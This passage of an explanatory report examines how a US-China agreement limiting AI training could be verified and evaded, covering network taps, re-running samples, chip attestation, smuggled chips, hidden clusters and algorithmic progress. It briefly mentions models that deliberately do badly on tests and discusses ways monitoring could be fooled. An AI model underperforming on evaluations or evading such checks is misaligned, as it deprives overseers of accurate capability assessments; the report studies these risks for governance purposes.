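Cankaya and colleagues estimate in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the site's price, and optical taps inside it between 0.2% and 1.5%. For a $10 billion site, that is less than $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million inside. Many of the parts already exist. Companies sell optical splitters in large numbers, and stock exchanges use fast programmable chips to process their traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device for the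 edge in a few months. Taps inside the data centre would take longer because the traffic is so heavy that inspectors would probably have to sample it. Taps for the short copper cables inside racks are harder still and would need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin.

Inspectors could limit network traffic instead of recording it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Text questions and answers are usually only kilobytes in size, while one full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights is about a terabyte, at one byte per weight. A single eight-chip H100 server can send a terabyte over its network connections in about 2.5 seconds, but a connection limited to 10 megabytes per second would take more than a day. Such a limit requires only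 small changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code. But researchers are developing ways to train with less communication, so the limit may slow training without preventing it.

### Re-running a random sample

Hashes can show that an owner has not altered its records. Inspectors can check whether those records describe what the chips did by repeating some of the work. Suppose the owner declares a permitted training run and supplies hashes of the code, the data and the weights saved at regular intervals. The inspectors choose some of the intervals between saves at random. For each one, a separate group of computers starts with the weights saved at the beginning, repeats the training and compares the result with the weights saved at the end. To check inference, the computers put the same questions to the declared model and compare its answers with the original ones.

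Sampling keeps the number of checks small. If 1% of the records are false and every false record fails the check, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, even among millions of records. This is roughly the situation at the Texas site, where a forbidden run would take up 1% of a month. For a run that took up only 0.1%, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks.

Accurate records can also fail a check. Chips round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, so repeating a calculation may not give exactly the same answer. Developers must either make their software fully repeatable or agree with the inspectors on how large a difference to accept. Accepting larger differences reduces false alarms but makes small deceptions harder to find.

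Finding somewhere to repeat the work is harder, because the computers that do it handle the owner's secrets and the inspectors have to trust the results. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a special data centre that both sides would verify. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to avoid them, in which ordinary fast hardware would do the heavy calculation and much simpler processors, each trusted by only one side, would compare the results and control what information leaves. A later version might use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it, but these are not yet practical at this scale.

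Re-running covers only declared work. To look for anything else, inspectors can have the owner erase a machine's memory and then confirm that nothing undeclared remains. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this takes about 24 hours for one of Nvidia's GB200 systems, because its disks are slow, or about 43 minutes without the disks. A weekly wipe would take up about 14% of a machine's working time with the disks, or 0.4% without them.

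### Metering and attestation built into chips

A chip could also record its own activity. Secure boot allows a chip to start only if it has approved system software. That software can log the chip's work and count its operations (metering). The chip then signs the log with a secret key (attestation), so inspectors can tell which chip produced it and that nobody has changed it since.

Baker and colleagues think such features could ultimately give inspectors the most complete view of a chip's work. One design in Ansari's review spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip but would use at most 0.5% of an H100's transistors. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and they do little to stop an owner from changing the figures. Ansari rates secure metering as technically plausible but still in need of research, with no working prototype.

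Another design puts a separate monitoring processor beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could develop and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chips down.

The hardest part is trust. China would have to believe that an American-designed chip was reporting accurately on an American company, and the chip's cryptographic key would have to stay secret even from the government that controlled the data centre.

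### Switching the chips off

If no method satisfies both sides, they can switch the chips off. Inspectors can use meters, seals and cameras to confirm that the chips have no power, without learning anything about the owner's software. Governments could do this today, but the owner would lose the income from the chips, and the site's customers would lose their service. If an H100 earns $2 an hour, shutting down 100,000 of them would cost the owner $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year.

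According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors who find something suspicious could first ask for an explanation, then investigate or demand more intrusive checks. Temporary shutdowns are another option, and could also serve as a stopgap until better verification methods are ready. Harack and colleagues conclude that rules about what data centres compute cannot yet be verified, so an agreement signed now would have to rely on shutdowns or very intrusive access.

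Shutdowns leave the chips in place, however. If the owner of the Texas site turned its chips back on, inspectors would notice immediately, but the site could pass the 10²⁴ limit seven hours later.

### How much protection do several layers give?

Baker and colleagues examined more than 20 verification methods and arranged the most promising into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer addresses all four of their questions, so a complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself. If one layer fails, the others may still detect a violation.

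Suppose that each layer has a 70% chance of catching a particular violation. If three layers fail independently of one another, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Now suppose that there is a 10% chance of a single fault that disables every layer at once, while each layer still catches 70% of violations overall. The chance of missing the violation is then four times as high:

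| How the layers fail | Chance that three layers miss a violation | Chance that six layers miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| 10% chance of a fault that disables all of them | 11% | 10% |
| Always together | 30% | 30% |

If the layers share a fault, going from three to six makes almost no difference. Some of the layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" do share weak points. Network taps and power sensors may depend on the same trusted computers to analyse their data. Interviews and whistleblower programmes both depend on employees who know about the violation and are willing to talk. A second set of trusted computers from a different supplier might therefore add more protection than another kind of sensor connected to the existing set.

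Repeating a check raises the chance of catching a violation, but only if the check can detect that kind of violation at all. In *Fides*, an open-source simulation of data-centre monitoring, one round of random checks has about a 46% chance of catching a small amount of hidden training. Ten rounds have more than a 99% chance, because each round draws a new sample.

The more a developer could gain by cheating, the more reliable the checks need to be. The earlier prisoner's dilemma table gave payoffs of 6 for mutual restraint, 7 for racing alone and 5 for a mutual race. With those payoffs, a 50% chance of detecting a violation in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, if detection leads to a mutual race. If racing alone were worth 100, because it brought sole control of superintelligence, the chance would have to be about 99%.

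### How soon could verification be ready?

Plan A, the proposed agreement between the United States and China mentioned earlier, comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a recommended scenario that delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring each country's data centres would take one to two years to get ready. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the plan and has recommended grants to organisations building the technology. Other estimates are longer, partly because they cover different things:

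| Source | Estimate | What it covers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1–2 years | Monitoring equipment for licensed data centres | Both governments cooperate and admit each other's auditors |
| Harack and colleagues | "Within a few years" | Checks on AI development and use in data centres | Serious effort, new monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified |
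| Ansari | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years of deployment | Mechanisms built into chips | Leading chip companies do the work, and enough new chips come into use |

Ansari's figure, from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, is the longest because it includes the time new chips take to spread. If chip companies started in January 2027, their mechanisms would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The AI Futures Project proposes adding equipment to existing data centres, which would avoid most of this delay. But its estimate of one to two years covers only getting the technology ready, and the two governments would also have to move their chips into licensed sites.

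Harack and colleagues deliberately consider a difficult case, in which developers can train large models across many small sites, methods improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties cover even that work. They still expect rules on data centres to be verifiable after five years of serious effort.

*Fides* reports that Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, reviewed 17 pieces of work that Plan A's monitoring system needs and rated most of them as not started or not on track.

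Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two test systems under way in 2026. Amodo is building one that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. These tests can show whether the basic methods work, but a rack holds only dozens of chips, and neither system has had to satisfy two rival governments. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on such tools.

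### Insecure chips, weak tests and espionage

Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government, which would make the chips' reports unreliable. Taps and power meters reduce this problem because inspectors do not have to trust the chips being monitored. Inspectors must still trust the monitors, however, and Cankaya and colleagues cite research that found no single way to prove that a processor is free of hidden changes. They propose letting each side check the other's devices from outside. Ansari argues that monitoring equipment need not be tamper-proof as long as inspectors can detect tampering. Nuclear inspectors use seals in the same way. The risk of detection can deter a government that wants to stay in the agreement, but not one that is ready to leave.

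Even if inspectors know exactly which model a site is running, they may also be unable to tell whether it is dangerous. MIRI's summary says that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, but that testing might catch up if an agreement slowed development. Harack and colleagues also list models that deliberately do badly on tests as an unsolved problem. A limit on computing power avoids most of this difficulty, because inspectors need only measure how much training took place. But governments would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improve, or develop better tests.

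Governments may also fear that inspections are a cover for spying. The proposed systems reduce this risk by releasing very little information. A million pass-or-fail results take up only 125 kilobytes, far too little to hold a model's weights. But a useful training method might fit into a few pages, so ideas are harder to protect than weights. Revealing the data centres' locations may matter less. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases.

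Military data centres are the hardest case, and governments might want to exempt them. The exemption would have to be very small, because a site with only 1,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in about a month.

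## Could a hidden project still race?

Inspectors at a declared data centre can check only the chips there. A government that wanted to race could secretly train a model on chips kept elsewhere, but it would have to obtain enough of them and avoid discovery until it had finished.

### Why control starts with chips

Advanced AI chips depend on very few companies. They require ASML's machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and TSMC's factories. They also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins the memory to the processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found no alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale.

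Inspectors at a few dozen sites could record every new AI chip and follow it to a monitored data centre. If a factory refused to admit them, governments could cut off its supply of chipmaking machines and memory chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

The United States already uses this concentration against China. Since 2022 it has required a licence to export the highest-performance chips and has refused licences for China by default, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026).

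### Smuggled, licensed and Chinese-made chips

Many chips have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The number smuggled each year roughly tripled, from 159,000 in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

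Epoch AI estimated this in two ways. Indictments and news reports about chips that went missing outside China gave about 530,000, after adjustments for false allegations and undiscovered cases. That figure depends heavily on a guess that journalists and authorities have uncovered about a quarter of the trade. Reports about dealers inside China and their sales gave about 700,000. The biggest case is an American indictment that accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting chips worth $2.5 billion, or roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the allegations have yet to be proved in court.

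Licensed sales are harder to follow because the policy keeps changing. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the export rules, and China imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports. American officials have also had to decide whether to license the H200, a stronger chip from 2024 that is far from obsolete. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on chips of the H200's generation. According to Epoch AI, the controls had loosened on paper by April 2026, but the effect on shipments was uncertain.

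By the same estimates, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories combined by the end of 2025. Excluding the imported H20s leaves about a million, less than 5% of the world's stock. Chinese factories supplied less than that, since some of the remaining chips were also imported. They were therefore still a minor source, though Meituan's 2026 model shows that their chips can now support serious training.

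Growing Chinese production weakens American export controls more than it would weaken a joint agreement, because the agreement would require China to admit inspectors to its factories too. Smuggling is a problem for both. An agreement would have to start from records of who owns which chips, and several hundred thousand chips have already disappeared from those records.

### Finding the chips that already exist

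Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcing an AI agreement into three problems. Governments must stop monitored chips from breaking the rules, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing undeclared chips.

They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first if the limit on training has to come down. Monitoring and tracking follow each chip, so they work much the same way whatever the limit is. A search has to find buildings, and a smaller site is enough to break a lower limit. Smaller sites are more numerous and harder to tell from ordinary ones.

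Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace most of these and leave about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

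Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell you where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which draws on permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the chips. The catalogue wasn't meant to be complete, and governments could demand records that an outside research group cannot see.

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Large sites need distinctive cooling equipment, while a site with 1,000 H100s can use equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. Electricity records have a similar limit. Somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s.

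These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government tried to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. Their 10-megawatt figure comes from a single piece of open research. Intelligence agencies have informants, intercepted communications and probably better instruments, so they may be able to find much smaller sites.

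### What could a hidden cluster train?

At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP in a year, two and a half times as much as Grok 4's training run.

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* at 10²⁵, and separate proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre at 10²⁷. The time a hidden cluster would need to reach each limit, or to match Grok 4, depends on its size:

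| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 5×10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 40 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 4 years | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 29 days | 58 days |

A site at the edge of what satellites can find would pass the lowest limit in three days but would need eight years to reach the highest. A government could therefore break the low limits almost at will, but they may still be worth having, because passing the 10²⁴ FLOP limit does not make a model dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, which is freely available, also passed it.

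A low limit gives other governments time to find a hidden project between its first violation and its first dangerous model. A site with 10,000 H100s would have to stay hidden for years if training a dangerous model takes around 10²⁷ FLOP, but only for a month if it takes 10²⁵. Nobody knows how much compute it takes, and better methods keep lowering the amount.

### When does the risk of discovery deter?

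Discovery deters a covert project only if it comes early enough for somebody to act on it. The condition is:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train and governments need two months to agree on a response and carry it out. A project with 100,000 H100s has a breakout time of 9.5 months, so rivals must discover it within 7.5 months of starting. A project with 500,000 H100s finishes in 58 days, so even immediate discovery would come too late. Rivals would have to notice the missing chips before training began.

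A longer breakout time makes rivals much more likely to discover a hidden project. If they have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, it has a 68% chance of staying hidden for seven and a half months but only a 0.2% chance of staying hidden for ten years. Even if the monthly chance is just 1%, the project has only a 30% chance of staying hidden for ten years. Whether a search succeeds can therefore depend more on how long the project takes than on how good the search is.

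The response also has to work. Sanctions might take years to hurt a government that expected to have superintelligence in six months. Bombing would be faster but could start a war. A rival with many more chips could instead resume its own training and overtake the covert project, but only if the agreement has left it with working data centres.

The evidence may also be unclear. Satellite images of an unexplained building and a rumour from a former employee might persuade an intelligence agency but not a president, and the accused government would deny that the project existed. Every month spent arguing over the evidence would delay the response by another month.

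### How Plan A would deal with a covert project

Plan A, the agreement proposed in *AI 2040*, tries to make the breakout time as long as possible. It would work in three steps, as Astral Codex Ten describes it:

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Chip companies may sell only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries check the factories.
2. They locate existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC help to trace the rest.
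3. They move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side can audit the other.

Training then resumes under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. Both figures are well above the 78% that Epoch AI could trace to an owner. Access to confidential sales records might close much of that gap, but no government has yet tried to count another's chips.

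The missing 1.5% could still be 3 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. That figure depends on the scenario's forecast that the world will have about 200 million at the start of 2029, which is not outlandish. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected 100 million by December 2027. Its assumed growth rate implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, compared with about 22 million implied by Epoch AI's smuggling figures.

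The scenario's Chinese covert project gets only part of this, about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the scenario's figure, not accounting for later discovery.

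Even 500,000 chips would be about three quarters of what xAI had at the end of 2025, and they could repeat the Grok 4 training run every month. Money would not be much of an obstacle. The chips would cost about $23 billion at the H100 price-performance given in Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*. The share of the US economy that went to NASA at the peak of the Apollo programme would now be $244 billion in a single year.

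### Why would it take more than a decade?

The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects such a project to need more than ten years to reach superintelligence. In the same scenario, companies that kept racing would get there about a year after the pause began. One reader asked why a covert project would need ten years to do what those companies could do in one.

A hidden project would be limited mostly by its computing power. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would otherwise go to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the covert project has. Developers use computing power for experiments as well as the final training run, so a project with enough for one large run may still be unable to work out what to train.

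The effect of a chip shortage on the speed of research is uncertain. If progress were proportional to computing power, the covert project would need 200 years to do one year's work. If progress rose with the square root of computing power, so that four times as many chips doubled the speed, it would need about 14 years. With a cube root, it would need about 6. The AI Futures Project's own model is more detailed, but this simple version shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 500,000, the square-root estimate falls from 14 years to 8.

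The estimate also assumes that the covert project cannot make up for its lack of chips with better methods. Plan A makes this harder to guarantee because it requires developers to publish their research, which a covert project can read. Unlike computing power, algorithms spread to covert projects, as *Additional research for Plan A* explains, so the AI Futures Project wants the monitored projects to advance mainly by adding chips while regulators hold back new algorithms.

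One critic in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion doubted that regulators could do this. The critic imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a harmless-looking improvement, other companies copying it, and officials taking months to notice that models had become more capable. The critic thought such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, but was far more confident that governments could control chips and factories, because they are physical objects.

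The risk from a hidden project depends just as much on when the deal begins. The scenario's deal begins about a year before AI can take over the coding in AI research. *Additional research for Plan A* warns that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins later. A hidden cluster could then run AI researchers instead of relying on a small number of trusted people, and half a million H100-equivalents would produce much more progress. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours, so a deal would have to begin well before then to match the scenario's timing.

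A covert project that takes a decade might also outlast its chips. A participant in the launch discussion thought that most AI chips fail after about five years, but was unsure of the figure. If that is right, a project cut off from new supplies would lose most of its computing power halfway through. It could make the chips last longer by using them less, but that would also slow its work.

### More open computing power, or less?

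The covert project in Plan A looks weak partly because everyone else has so much computing power. If a stricter agreement shut down most data centres or dismantled the factories that make chips, the same hidden chips would be a much larger share of the computing power that remained.

The AI Futures Project argued against a proposal to destroy the chip supply chain on the grounds that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might be decisive if nobody else had any. By 2040, the covert project could be a few years from automating AI research while negotiations dragged on elsewhere.

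The proposal's supporter was less worried, arguing that countries that had blown up their own chip factories would obviously be serious. The supporter put the chance that spies would uncover the project at over 70%, and thought somebody would probably then bomb it. The supporter also argued that even a secret superintelligence would need factories and robots before it could overpower anyone, and that other countries would notice these in a world without advanced computing. But this last argument assumes that superintelligence needs a visible industrial build-up, which is hard to be sure of.

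Plan A has the opposite weakness. If the deal collapses, both sides can race with many more chips, so the plan also provides for destroying data centres built after the deal. Governments have to choose between the risk of a relatively strong hidden project and the risk of a very fast open race.

### Would a covert project be worth trying?

According to the scenario, a covert project has less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win, so it would not be worth attempting. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could benefit even if its project never succeeded, because the agreement would slow the United States down in the meantime.

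A hidden project may be worth attempting even with a 10% chance of winning. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 6 and a mutual race is worth 5. If failure means discovery and a return to racing, a 10% chance justifies the attempt when victory is worth more than 15.

If the project fails only because it is slow, and nobody ever discovers it, the country running it still gets 6 from the agreement, like everyone else, and loses only the cost of the chips. Even a small chance of winning could then justify the attempt. A long breakout time therefore deters a country only if rivals are likely to find the project during those years and the country would lose something it values when they did.

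The AI Futures Project says its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain. Its estimate is still the most developed one available. It suggests that if a deal starts early, covers nearly all chips and keeps new methods from spreading, a hidden project would probably be too slow to win before somebody found it. If any of those conditions fails, half a million hidden chips may be enough to race.

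## How long would a barrier based on computing power last?

A hidden project with too few chips to train a dangerous model today might have enough in a few years without adding a single one, because algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute required. Suppose a dangerous model takes 1,000 times as much compute as a hidden project has. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the barrier lasts ln(1,000) ÷ ln(r) years. The table gives the result in years for this gap and for two smaller ones:

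| Yearly fall in the compute needed | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 | 17 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The top row is for the case where governments restrict research as well as chips. Seizing 90% of the project's chips would make the gap ten times wider, but that adds only 2.1 years if progress is 3-fold a year and about seven months if it is 60-fold. Slowing progress from 10-fold to 3-fold a year makes the barrier last more than twice as long, however wide the gap is.

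### Why estimates run from 3-fold to 60-fold

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much training compute models of similar ability from different years took. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, but does far better on a broad test of knowledge. From these and other GPT models, Ho works out that the compute needed for a given score fell 2- to 5-fold a year.

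Larger studies either fit a line to the models that reached a given score with the least compute or fit an equation that links compute, capability and release date. The best-known figure, 3-fold, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability and arrived at 6-fold. The 60-fold figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025).

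| Source | Yearly fall | Range given | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Mostly pre-training, without models that learned from stronger ones |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training, including post-training |
| Scher | 16- or 60-fold, depending on the average | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | The cheapest way to match an existing model, 2023–2025 |

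Scher tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of a dozen scores on a general index of AI ability. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year. A weighted average was 57-fold, which Scher rounds up to 60, but it depends heavily on one score for which the requirement seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year. Without that score, the weighted average is about 25-fold. Developers may also have tuned recent models to do well on the tests. One critic thought the method unreliable for such reasons but agreed that 3-fold was too low, and expected the compute needed for one score to fall 13-fold over the following year.

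The lower estimates have problems too. The 3-fold figure covers only the period before developers began training models to reason at length. It also relies on the assumption that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. Correcting for this could greatly raise or lower the estimate.

Much of the disagreement arises because the figures describe different kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly followers match something a leader has already done. Followers can train on the leader's outputs, read about its methods and be sure that the goal is reachable. If an agreement stopped everyone before anybody had built a dangerous model, a hidden project would have no leader to follow, so the 16- and 60-fold figures probably overstate how fast the barrier would erode. They fit better if a dangerous model already exists in a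 licensed data centre and the hidden project is trying to reproduce it.

### Does progress itself need large amounts of compute?

A shortage of chips might slow the search for better methods or make those methods less useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together saved less than 90%.

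Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3×10¹⁶ FLOP. The Transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data both help most in large runs. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that these two advances account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

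For small training runs, they estimate that progress from 2012 to 2023 reduced the computing power needed by a factor of less than 100, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000. A factor of 100 over eleven years is about 1.5 per year. At that rate, the barrier in the example lasts 17 years.

This is reassuring about a small group with a few chips, but much less reassuring about a state. The experiments used under 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could do a billion times as much computation in a year. The study also leaves out post-training and most improvements in data, which Ho thinks may account for the bulk of recent progress.

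Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute behind each original paper. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute. A cap set at either the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half.

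All the experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s could repeat them in under two hours.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much compute researchers used. The compute used to develop new methods has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level might start to matter. But researchers with fewer chips would probably learn to use them more carefully.

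Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a more hopeful finding about caps. A team at the University of Chicago found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The two findings are compatible. Researchers invented the Transformer on one machine with eight chips, but much of its value appears only in large training runs. A hidden project without the compute for such runs could have an equally good idea and be unable to tell it from worse ones.

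### Splitting a training run across small sites

The chips in a large training run normally sit close together because they constantly exchange updates. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways developers may avoid this constraint. Large companies can link data centres in different places, and communities can pool their chips over the internet.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Inspectors could still visit a dozen giant sites. Small sites are a bigger problem because Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Fifty such clusters could together perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, ten times the agreement's limit, if splitting the work didn't reduce efficiency. At 2025 prices, the chips would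 cost about $25 million.

Splitting training across clusters raises its cost, and governments could raise it further by limiting each cluster's memory as well as its computing speed. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a limit on speed alone lets evaders choose older chips that are slow but have plenty of memory, so each cluster can hold a larger model. Limiting memory to the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s would cut the largest model a cluster can hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. An evader would then need about five times as many clusters to train an equally good model and would pay roughly 50% more for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A government evading the limit could easily afford that, but it would have about five times as many sites to hide.

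In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of distributed training, though a competent evader might disguise them. Evaders could also rent chips from several cloud companies at once. Ansari notes that software for recognising training is less accurate when the work is split among companies.

### Other ways round a limit on training

Models can make up for some training by computing longer on each problem. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. One gain of that size would shorten the barrier's life by 2.1 years if progress is otherwise threefold a year. If dangerous results required enormous amounts of computation when the model is used, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already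 be watching those. But if little computation were enough, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

Chips also get cheaper. According to Scher and Thiergart, a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. For an actor with a fixed yearly budget, this shortens the 6.3-year barrier to about 5 years and the 17-year barrier to about 10. Lower prices don't help a project that can't get new chips.

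Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That reduction equals about three years of progress at the rate of 3-fold per year. But distillation only brings a follower closer to a model that already exists, so it would help a hidden project much less under an agreement that stopped the leaders too.

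Published weights save even more computing power, because anyone can download them and continue training the model. According to estimates collected by Epoch AI, individual post-training techniques have often improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A limit that counts only pre-training would not cover this work.

Finally, AI systems that do AI research could speed up the search for better methods. If they doubled the pace of progress, every barrier in the first table would last half as long. Ho gives about a 15% chance that full automation of AI research would cut compute requirements 100,000-fold in a single year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold gap would close in about seven months. Ho thinks a shortage of compute for large training runs would probably prevent progress that fast.

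### Why a dangerous model that already exists defeats the limit

All these calculations assume that nobody has yet trained the dangerous model. Once somebody has, a hidden project needs only a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them, instead of 1,000 times its own compute. The weights of the largest open models would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could run a dangerous model of that size.

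Deleting the model would not restore the barrier, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Developers save many versions during training and spread the weights over many chips, so many copies exist by the time training ends. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and adds that a developer could secretly extract weights from its own hardware much more easily than an outsider could. Rival governments would therefore have to monitor even small clusters, perhaps indefinitely.

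Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could build a dangerous successor or if someone could modify it to cause such harm. An agreement would have to stop training before any such model existed, and nobody knows how to recognise that point in advance.

### Barnett's fifteen ways to lose control

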